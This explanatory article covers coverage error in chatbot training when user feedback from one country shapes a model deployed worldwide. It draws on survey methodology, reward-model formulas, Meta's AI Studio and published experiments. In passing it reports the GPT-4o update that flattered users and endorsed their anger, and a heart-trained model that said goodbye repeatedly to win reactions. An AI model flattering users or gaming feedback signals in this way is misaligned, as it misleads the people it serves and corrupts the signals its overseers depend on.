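# Coverage error when user feedback from one country shapes a global AI model

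## What is coverage error, and how does user feedback reach a later model?

In survey research, coverage error is the difference between the result for the people a data source can reach and the true result for everyone the researcher wants to describe. The idea applies to AI because companies that run chatbots collect their users' ratings and train later models partly on them. If a company releases a chatbot in one country, trains a successor on a year of ratings from there, and sells the successor in a hundred countries, the ratings leave out people in the other ninety-nine.

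In an example with invented numbers, a user asks whether to take a job abroad when their parents object. Response A tells the user to decide alone, and response B tells them to keep talking until the family agrees. In the home country, 73% of users prefer A. If the company could ask its users in all hundred countries, it would find that only 40% prefer A. The home-country ratings make A look like a clear favorite, but most people who will use the later model would prefer B.

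The *target population* is the people whose values or preferences the company wants the model to reflect, here the users in all hundred countries. The *covered population* is the part of the target population that has some chance of supplying feedback, here the home-country users. *Coverage error* is the difference between the result for the covered population and the true result for the target population. In this example it is 73 minus 40, or 33 percentage points. Its size depends on the target the company picks, so the same ratings would have no coverage error if the company meant to serve only the home country.

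Usage varies a little. *3.3.1 Representation*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, uses "coverage error" for any mismatch between the two groups of people and "coverage bias" for the distortion that results if the missing people differ from the rest. Only the distortion matters for a trained model, and it can be zero even when the groups don't match. If the other ninety-nine countries agreed with the home country about A and B, ratings from the home country would give the right answer for everyone.

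### Sampling, nonresponse and measurement error

Ratings can also mislead for reasons other than coverage. One is sampling error, the chance variation that comes from using a random sample. If the company picks 2,000 home-country ratings at random and finds 73% for A, another random 2,000 would give a slightly different figure, usually within about two points. Newspapers report this as a poll's margin of error. A larger sample reduces sampling error but leaves the 33-point gap unchanged.

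Nonresponse error arises when people who could have answered do not, and differ from those who do. Almost all chatbot users are nonrespondents. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart reaction. In a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on roughly 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A home-country user who never presses the thumbs button still belongs to the covered population because they could have pressed it, while users in the other ninety-nine countries could not. Nonresponse and coverage error can be hard to distinguish on online platforms. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) point out in *TED-On* that if a platform's design or customs discourage some people so much that they leave no relevant trace, nobody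 can tell them apart from people the platform never reached.

Measurement error is a mismatch between what a person thinks and what the record seems to show. Han and colleagues noticed that users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note. In their data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. An engineer who takes every heart to mean "good answer" will misread some of them. Rating instructions also cause measurement error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so two raters can disagree on the label while answering different questions. Some raters also contradict themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

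*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) lists the reverse fault, overcoverage, in which the data source includes units that do not belong to the target population. Automated accounts that rate a chatbot's responses would be an example.

The classic survey failure combined coverage error with nonresponse. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed straw ballots to about 10 million people, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registrations. About 2.4 million ballots came back, and the magazine used them to forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt for the presidency. Roosevelt won in a landslide. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, because during the Depression telephones and cars belonged mostly to better-off people.

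*“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes less of the error to the list than to nonresponse. It uses a 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Roosevelt took 62.5% of the two-party vote and the *Digest* gave him 42.9%, an error of 19.6 points. Lusinchi assigns 5.9 of those points to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse, which mattered because Landon's supporters were much more likely to return their ballots. The political scientist Peverill Squire had earlier made a rough calculation from the same survey, attributing 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Both estimates depend on what 764 people remembered months later, so the exact shares are uncertain, but nonresponse accounts for a substantial part of the error in both.

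The *Digest*'s list included Roosevelt voters, who made up a majority of it by Lusinchi's estimate, but a company with ratings from one country has nobody from the other ninety-nine. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) use almost this case in *balance*, their paper on a software package for correcting skewed samples, to show where correction stops working. If researchers want to learn about North America but survey only the United States, they write, no amount of background information is likely to make the sample represent Canada.

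### From a reaction to a trained model

Ratings, emoji reactions and continued use are *deployment feedback*, meaning signals from real users of a released model. This feedback takes two main forms. An app may show two responses side by side and ask which is better, which produces *preference data*, a record of which of two or more responses a person preferred. Or it may show one response with a thumbs or heart button and record the click, or its absence, as a yes/no label.

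Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a model that predicts which responses people will like and that serves to train another model. For preference data the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full. Each response gets a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

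P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, then e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so the formula gives 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%.

Engineers have the choices and need the scores, so they work backwards. For each record, the reward model scores both responses, and the formula turns the scores into a probability for the choice the person made. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 for a user who chose A and 1.31 for a user who chose B. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty as low as possible. For a single pair of responses on which 73% of raters chose A, the average penalty is lowest when A leads by ln(73/27), or about 1.

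If all hundred countries had supplied ratings in proportion to their users, 40% would have chosen A, and the best-fitting difference would be ln(40/60), about −0.4. The home-country ratings instead put A ahead by 1. The 33-point coverage error has therefore reversed the order of the two responses, and the next stage of training works from that order.

The formula does not account for who gave the rating. The score depends only on the user's prompt and the response, so a reward model can score the same advice differently in Portuguese and in Japanese. However, it can learn a real difference in taste only if its data include prompts and ratings from people using each language. When raters disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise between their preferences, and people who gave no feedback have no effect on them.

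Yes/no labels carry feedback to a later model in a slightly different way. Han and colleagues labeled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They built a set of a million such examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that positives would not be too rare, and trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a given response would receive a heart. Because nonresponse is recorded as 0, a user who liked an answer but never uses reactions produces the same label as a user who hated it.

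The last stage is to train the later model against the reward model. The later model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Han and colleagues had the model write four responses per prompt and combined three reward models to score them. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety had 0.3, and the heart predictor had 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The tone also became more cheerful. In the aggressive version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had shown no sign of leaving.

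So some users' habit of hearting farewells changed how the model behaved toward everyone in that arm of the test. That was measurement error. Coverage error could reach a model the same way, since nothing in the procedure checks whether the raters resemble the people who will use the resulting model.

Feedback can also shape a later model without being used to train it. Lambert notes that some applications use their users' choices only to compare models. Han and colleagues built a predictor of when users will give a response a heart. Across ten candidate models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users actually gave hearts, and they recommend the score as one of the checks a model should pass before release. If the users behind such a check all live in one country, their preferences help decide which model the rest of the world gets.

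### Where a country's norms could enter

One source of coverage error is what users ask. Han and colleagues drew the prompts for the heart portion of training from real conversations, and the hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. If nobody in the home country asks how cousins should split the cost of a funeral, the reward model gets no comparisons on the subject and has to extrapolate from unrelated ones.

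Users in different countries may also reward different things. *PLURAL* (2026) reports a blind comparison in which people in India, Japan and Brazil chose between a model trained on a global dataset of values and an unadapted baseline. The probability of preferring the globally trained model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the researchers could not distinguish it from 0.5. This weakly suggests that the same change to a model can please people in one country more than in another, but it is not a test of whether the three countries really differ. The participants were also online survey-takers, not a cross-section of their countries.

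Feedback from one country can misrepresent even that country, because some people react to messages more than others. When 0.1% of messages get a heart, most of the hearts come from people who give them often, and these people may be younger, lonelier or more effusive than the rest of the country.

### Other influences on a model's values

User feedback is one of several influences on a model. The model first trains on a vast amount of text, which already expresses attitudes. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Hired annotators supply much of the preference data, and Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets behind the most popular models. Companies also write rules. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI starts from the principles in a document called the Model Spec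 and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to apply them.

It is not settled how much user feedback can change a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of several open models on topics such as immigration and abortion over the course of training. Most of the change happened quickly, during supervised fine-tuning. In one model, fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of the training steps. Training on a standard preference dataset afterward moved that probability by 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the data. The preferred and rejected responses mostly expressed the same values, so comparing them gave little information about values. When they built artificial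 pairs that differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

An OpenAI update from April 2025 suggests that user feedback can affect a model's behavior even when it is only one signal among many. The company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the fact, and it concerns tone more than values.

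A developer who finds a coverage gap can try to correct it by reweighting the existing data or collecting more. *Reweighting* means counting some records more than others so that the data match the target population on known traits. *Post-stratification* is reweighting by group, where each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the data. A group with 20% of the people and 5% of the records gets a weight of 4, but weighting cannot help a country with no records. *Targeted collection* means gathering new data from the people whom the existing data miss. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one example, the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses by their own opinion instead of a company's rubric.

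## When does feedback come from only one country?

A developer's feedback can come from one country because the product launched there first, or because a government cut off users elsewhere. The best-documented launch of this kind is Meta's AI Studio, which opened in the United States in July 2024. Meta then released a new model for it every few weeks, trained partly on users' conversations. In June 2026, US government restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI narrowed access for a few weeks. The published accounts of both episodes don't break feedback down by country, so they don't prove that one country's feedback shaped a global model. Once a product opens more widely, the developer gets feedback from many countries but may get very little from most of them.

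### AI Studio

Meta began rolling out AI Studio in the United States on July 29, 2024 (Meta, 2024). The service let people design chatbot characters, such as a cooking teacher or a stand-in for an Instagram creator, and share them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind these characters. Meta made seven versions of the model before the public launch and eight more between August 2024 and March 2025. In August 2026 it stopped letting people create new characters, but existing ones remain active and are moving to newer models.

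The launch dates suggest that Americans supplied most or all of the early public conversations. The service had reached Canada and 15 other countries by March 12, 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Meta AI Studio Expands to Canada, Letting Users Create Custom AIs* (2025), and seven of the eight public versions had come out by then. But some of those countries may have had access earlier. Nie and colleagues track how often the model replied in the user's language starting with version 13, released on January 5, 2025, and they include a separate row for Hindi in India. They also corrected Hindi failures that they found in live traffic. Indian users therefore probably had access before March, and the most likely period of US-only traffic is from the launch to version 12 in November 2024.

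That is an inference from dates. Nie and colleagues do not give the country mix of the traffic for any version.

Meta's team does explain how it chose conversations. It had far too many to train on, so it cut them down in three steps. First, it removed conversations that raised privacy or safety problems. Then it used a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and removed near-duplicates, whose numbers were close together. Last, it sampled from the rest so that the mix matched either the original traffic or targets set in advance. For example, first turns of a conversation had to make up at least 10% of the sample, and no single character could supply more than 3%. The team also tracked locale and language to "ensure diverse and representative coverage across user populations."

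Sampling by locale can correct an imbalance among countries that already have users. If 95% of conversations came from the United States and 5% from Canada, Meta could still draw half its sample from each. But neither sampling by locale nor reweighting can help a country with no records. The team said its ideal sample would represent the target distribution of user traffic, which leaves out countries where the service hasn't launched.

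Users supplied the conversations, but trained annotators did most of the judging. They read the sampled conversations, or chatted with the characters themselves, and picked the more engaging of two responses. Their choices trained the main reward model. Nie and colleagues do not say where the annotators lived, and annotators need not live where the users do. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Recruiting US Employees To Build AI Chatbots In Hindi* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Meta was hiring contractors in the United States to develop Hindi chatbots for users in India. A US launch would therefore have determined what the training conversations were about, while the preferences came from annotators in an unknown mix of countries.

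Users' own reactions played a smaller part in training. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. For each user prompt, a model wrote several responses, which the team ranked partly by these predictions. The best response became a training example if its score cleared a threshold. Nie and colleagues decided against rewarding the model directly for predicted thumbs-ups, partly because thumbs-ups, like hearts, tended to come with goodbyes.

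Users also influenced the model through live tests. For each update, Meta randomly assigned some users to the new version and others to the old one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over a week. It measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and engagement depth (how much they used it, among those who used it). One test compared two training algorithms, and Meta adopted the one that gave 1.52% more breadth. If everyone in such a test lived in the United States, Meta chose how to train the model partly from Americans' habits, wherever its annotators lived.

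### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, looks at first like a coverage failure. Before each release, the team calculated a win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from contractors, researchers and content specialists. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

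| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Gap in points | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 2.8 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | 27.0 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 1.5 | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | 10.8 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | 5.4 | +0.41% | +5.0% |

The live test suggests a fault other than coverage error. The product's own users did not engage more with version 12. If coverage error had been the problem, the users who supplied the traffic would have liked that version, and people elsewhere would have disliked it. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, saying that training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model scored highly but had little basis for judging. The version also used too many emojis. The user and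 internal groups differed in why they were chatting, and nobody has reported that they differed by country.

Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, along with any win rate above 65%. The 65% rule is doubtful. They write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and was one of their most successful releases. The gap separates version 12, the one failure, from the others more clearly, but one failure is weak evidence for a rule.

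A developer could make the same comparison between prompts from the home country and prompts from abroad. But it would also need judgments from people abroad, because a reward model trained only on American preferences would apply those preferences to Brazilian prompts too.

The AI Studio data also give a reason to doubt that a reward model will work well on people it has no data from. On existing conversations, a reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 23, 2024 matched annotators' preferences on 72.5% of pairs from that batch but 57.2% from the October 18 batch, where guessing would give 50%. For conversations that annotators held themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch. The product was the same and the annotation guidelines had hardly changed, so a new country might well be harder for the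 model than a new month, though Nie and colleagues did not test this.

### The US restrictions of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

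The order restricted access by nationality, so it would have cut off a Brazilian living in Boston but not an American living in Tokyo. If Anthropic had applied the order that way, the covered population for Fable 5 would have included only Americans. But the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. For more than two weeks, nobody could use Fable 5 or give feedback on it.

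The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Mythos 5 did go through a US-only stage. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on June 26 the government let Anthropic release it to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Four days later Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, some of them abroad. On July 1 Anthropic announced that access to both models was back, though Quartz (2026) described Mythos 5 as still restricted when OpenAI's next model went public on July 9. The US institutions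 were given the model for defensive security work, so any feedback from them would be of little help in deciding how it should answer a question about family duty.

That OpenAI model was GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it in a limited preview on June 26, to around 20 companies according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Customers needed clearance from the US government before they could use it, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Their article mentions no nationality requirement, so calling the preview US-only would go too far. The preview ended with a public launch on July 9, after further government testing. A source told Axios' *Scoop* that officials had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official replied that companies need no such permission.

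OpenAI said it would keep testing with its partners during the preview, so their reactions may have affected the release. Neither company is publicly known to have trained a later model on feedback from these weeks. But the restrictions show that a government can shrink a model's user base within hours, and that the first users to return may all belong to one country's institutions.

### Users whose feedback never arrives

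A model can have users all over the world while its developer gets feedback from only one country. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. A company in Kenya could then build a chatbot on the model, and the Kenyan users' ratings would go to that company. The developer would have ratings only from its own app, whose users might all be in China.

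Privacy law could create a similar gap at a later stage. If a law barred a developer from training on one region's conversations, the developer would have to remove them before sampling, so setting a higher target for that region could not put them in the sample. People there might use the product every day and still be outside the covered population.

### Thin coverage

When a country does supply feedback, there may be too little of it to train the model well. This may have happened with Hindi at Meta, where AI Studio's model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, or added English translations they hadn't asked for. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favored English responses to Hindi prompts. They do not say why, but a shortage of Hindi comparisons would be one explanation.

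The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added training examples based on failures in live traffic. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. The broader figures improved less, with the share of replies that matched the user's language rising from 62.1% in version 13 to 85.6% in version 15 for Hindi, and from 58.2% to 98.0% for Spanish.

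Meta could detect and fix this problem because software can count replies in the wrong language. But that check would miss a reply that gave an Indian user typically American advice in fluent Hindi.

Thin coverage also makes it hard to tell whether a change to a model has worked in a given country. Han and colleagues used heart reactions from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, for training. The hearts probably came from many countries, since the assistant was available in 22 by the time it gained Hindi, according to Inc42's *Meta AI Expands Language Support With Hindi And Hindi-Romanised Script*. In their live test, Han and colleagues found that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They do not break the rise down by country, so it could have been worldwide or concentrated in a few large markets.

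A country split would have been uninformative for most countries anyway, because hearts are so rare. Each arm of the test had a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, the baseline model would receive about 1,000 hearts, and the most aggressively trained model about 1,280. Han and colleagues calculate the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, as

SE = √( p_t(1 − p_t)/n + p_c(1 − p_c)/n )

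Here p_t and p_c are the heart rates for the new and baseline models, and n is the number of prompts in each arm. If a country has 2% of the traffic, or 20,000 prompts per arm, and the new model raises hearts by 28% there too, the baseline would get about 20 hearts and the new model about 26. The difference in rates would be 0.028 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.034, so chance alone could easily produce it.

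A difference is significant at the usual 95% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. By that standard, confirming a 28% gain from one country's data alone takes roughly 112,000 prompts per arm, so the country must supply at least 11% of the traffic. Confirming the milder version's 9.7% gain takes about 855,000 prompts per arm, or about 86% of the traffic.

Losses are just as hard to see. If the new model halved the number of hearts in the 2% country, from 20 to 10, the drop would fall within the 95% margin of error. It would also lower the worldwide total by only 10 hearts in 1,000, which is less than the gains elsewhere would add. Meta could find such a drop by running a much longer test and splitting the results by country.

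## Does feedback from one country give a model that country's values?

Ratings from a particular group can change how a model behaves, but the few direct experiments have not shown that they give it a country's opinions. In the closest test, researchers trained copies of a small model, each on ratings from one of four countries, and no copy moved reliably toward its own country's survey answers. A larger experiment found that training on women's ratings instead of men's, or liberals' instead of conservatives', changed a model's toxicity or emotional awareness by 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Much of a finished model's apparent national outlook seems to come from its initial training text.

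### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

To find out whose opinions a model shares, researchers give it questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. Many use GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled it for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries about their beliefs.

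For each question, the researchers record the probability that the model gives to each answer option and the share of a country's respondents who chose it. Call these two sets of percentages P and Q, and their average M. Durmus and colleagues score their similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance:

similarity = 1 − √( H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2 ), where H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the options. The similarity is 1 if the model and the country answer identically and 0 if they never choose the same option. The country's overall score is its average similarity over all questions.

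One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If all other answers count as one option, the entropy is 0.103 for the model's distribution, 0.978 for the Americans' and 0.747 for the average of the two distributions. The mean of the first two entropies is 0.540, so the similarity is 1 − √(0.747 − 0.540), or 0.55. The table gives the same calculation for two other countries and an imaginary model that answers by flipping a coin.

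| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model | Similarity to a coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The model's answers are most similar to those of people in the United States, but on this question Russians' answers are even more similar to Americans', at 0.63. The coin flip scores higher than the model in every country, although it favors no answer. A high score can therefore mean that a model's answers match a country's views, or only that the model splits its answers evenly where the country is divided.

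The same questions can test a reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) scores each answer option as a response and checks whether options chosen by more people in a given country score higher.

Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose human feedback came mostly from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked questions in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

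This fits the idea that American raters produce an American model, but the model had trained mostly on English text, which could have had the same effect. Durmus and colleagues also compared versions with different amounts of feedback training and were surprised to find that the amount had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. If the raters had been the main source of the model's opinions, more training on their feedback should have brought those opinions closer to theirs.

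A model can also match several countries without leaning toward any one of them. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company. The model matched its six closest countries about equally well, and those countries mostly agreed with one another. The researchers concluded that it had picked up an average view across countries.

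### An experiment with four countries

A cleaner test starts from one model and changes only the raters' country. Stanford researchers did this in *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model (0.5 billion parameters) from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each copy learned from about 600 preference pairs from raters in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico.

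The pairs came from the PRISM dataset, which records how 1,500 people in 75 countries judged chatbot responses (*PRISM-X*, 2026). For each pair, the Stanford team took the responses that a rater had scored highest and lowest. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response more likely without a separate reward model. They used only everyday conversations, leaving out those about values or controversial subjects, to test whether a model could pick up raters' national opinions from neutral material.

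The team then compared each copy with all four countries on GlobalOpinionQA. All four copies had a similarity of about 0.74 to American and British opinion, and about 0.70 to 0.72 to Chilean and Mexican opinion. The team also calculated each copy's own-country advantage, its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three. This was +0.022 for the American copy, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean. All four confidence intervals included zero.

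Those four figures would look much the same if the training had had no effect. Suppose every copy scored 0.74 against the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.71 against Chile and Mexico. The American copy's advantage would be 0.74 minus the average of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71, which is +0.02, and the Chilean copy's would be −0.02. Comparing different copies on one country's answers is more informative. The British copy matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean copy did, by 0.0024. If feedback from a country gave a model that country's values, the Chilean copy would have been the closer match.

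The American and British copies did differ slightly in style. Across 290 responses, three of the 22 features compared differed reliably. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. A classifier using these features identified the copy correctly 52.7% of the time (±9.6 points), no better than guessing. Two copies trained on different batches of American ratings would probably also differ a little, so these differences may have nothing to do with nationality.

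The result is weak evidence about a commercial model trained on a year of feedback from one country. Six hundred pairs is very little data, whereas Meta's heart predictor trained on a million examples. A model with 0.5 billion parameters may also be too small for its survey answers to reflect coherent opinions, in which case they would be partly noise. The Chilean and Mexican comparisons were also weaker because they used about 200 to 500 survey questions each, against about 1,000 for the United States and the United Kingdom.

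The neutral topics matter most, because a user's preference for one packing list over another carries almost no information about their views on family duty or immigration. Neutral conversations are an extreme case of the weakness that Bhatia and colleagues found in standard preference data, where both responses in a pair mostly express the same values. Real users also ask about their parents, marriages and politics. The Stanford result is therefore evidence against models picking up users' opinions from unrelated conversations, but it does not show whether a country's ratings of value-laden advice would change the advice a model gives.

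### Ratings from Americans and Germans

An experiment with more raters and bigger models shows that a group's judgments can influence a model trained on them, although the groups were not countries. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people online, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. A model without safety filters wrote the responses, and was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. German participants saw translations.

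Ali and colleagues estimated how each trait of a rater affected the ratings while holding the other traits constant. Their results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between two groups. For toxicity, the ratio for men compared with women was 0.82. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. Asterisks below mark the statistically significant ratios.

| Raters compared | Toxicity | Emotional awareness | Sensitivity |
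| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germans with Americans | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Men with women | 0.82* | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Conservatives with liberals | 0.94 | 1.27* | 1.28* |
| Black with white raters | 1.02 | 1.44* | 1.58* |

Country made no significant difference to these three qualities, or to stereotyping and helpfulness, but it may still matter. The reported toxicity figures are compatible with a true German ratio from about 0.8 to 1.1, a range that includes an effect as large as the one for gender. Germany and the United States are also both rich Western countries, and the prompts covered only one subject.

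The country figure compares Germans with Americans of the same age, gender, politics and ethnicity, so it also leaves out differences that come from each country's mix of these groups. If one country has a larger share of conservatives, its average rating of emotional awareness could be higher even when conservatives in both countries agree. A developer would care about this difference because a model trained on that country's ratings would learn from the average.

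Next, the team trained separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. It compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black raters, but did not train any models by country. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained copies' responses for toxicity or emotional awareness.

Model copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than copies trained on men's. For emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on white raters' scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Each effect was limited to the quality that the group had rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not measurably change emotional awareness.

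The toxicity result makes sense if a group's threshold for toxicity carries over into the model. Women rated more responses as toxic than men did, and the models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text. The emotional awareness results are harder to interpret because they depend on GPT-4o-mini's scoring. Black raters saw more awareness in the responses than white raters did, yet the models trained on Black raters' ratings scored lower. Those ratings may have trained the models toward a different standard of awareness from the one reflected in GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with those scores about 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether Black raters would have agreed.

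How the team combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while training on the majority verdict lowered it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. A developer with feedback from one country could therefore change its model considerably by choosing a different way to combine conflicting ratings.

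### Evidence from released models

Before these experiments, the main evidence came from comparing released chat models with their earlier versions. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined nine models with about 7 billion parameters, at different stages between raw text training and the finished chatbot. The models are now old, all from the Llama 2 or Mistral families, but few later studies have covered as many kinds of effect.

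One test had models read conversations from a guessing game and work out the secret word from the players' hints. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before chat training, the models did about equally badly with all three dialects. Afterward they did better with all three, but improved most with American English. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians, and the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Preference training changed the results far less.

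Training aimed at English speakers often helped people who use other languages. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. In a second test, where models had to find the answer to a question in a passage, two of the four chat models improved in most languages. The fine-tuning data for one of these, Tülu, was 13.1% non-English, though its developers had meant to use English. That data included only 71 examples in Bengali, the only language in which all four chat models got worse at this test.

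Models' opinions moved toward American opinion in a study by Ryan and colleagues, which used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had all answered. The study measured how much closer each model was to American opinion than to another country's. For Llama 2, chat training raised this gap from 0.3 to 4.5 points against Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 against China. Against Nigeria the gap went from −2.5 to 3.5, which means the model had been closer to Nigerian opinion before chat training and was closer to American opinion afterward. The gaps with Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

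These shifts are the most direct sign that chat training can Americanize a model's opinions, but they can't be traced to American raters. Three of the four chat models were trained on judgments from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human preferences. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference training, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the example responses it was also trained on.

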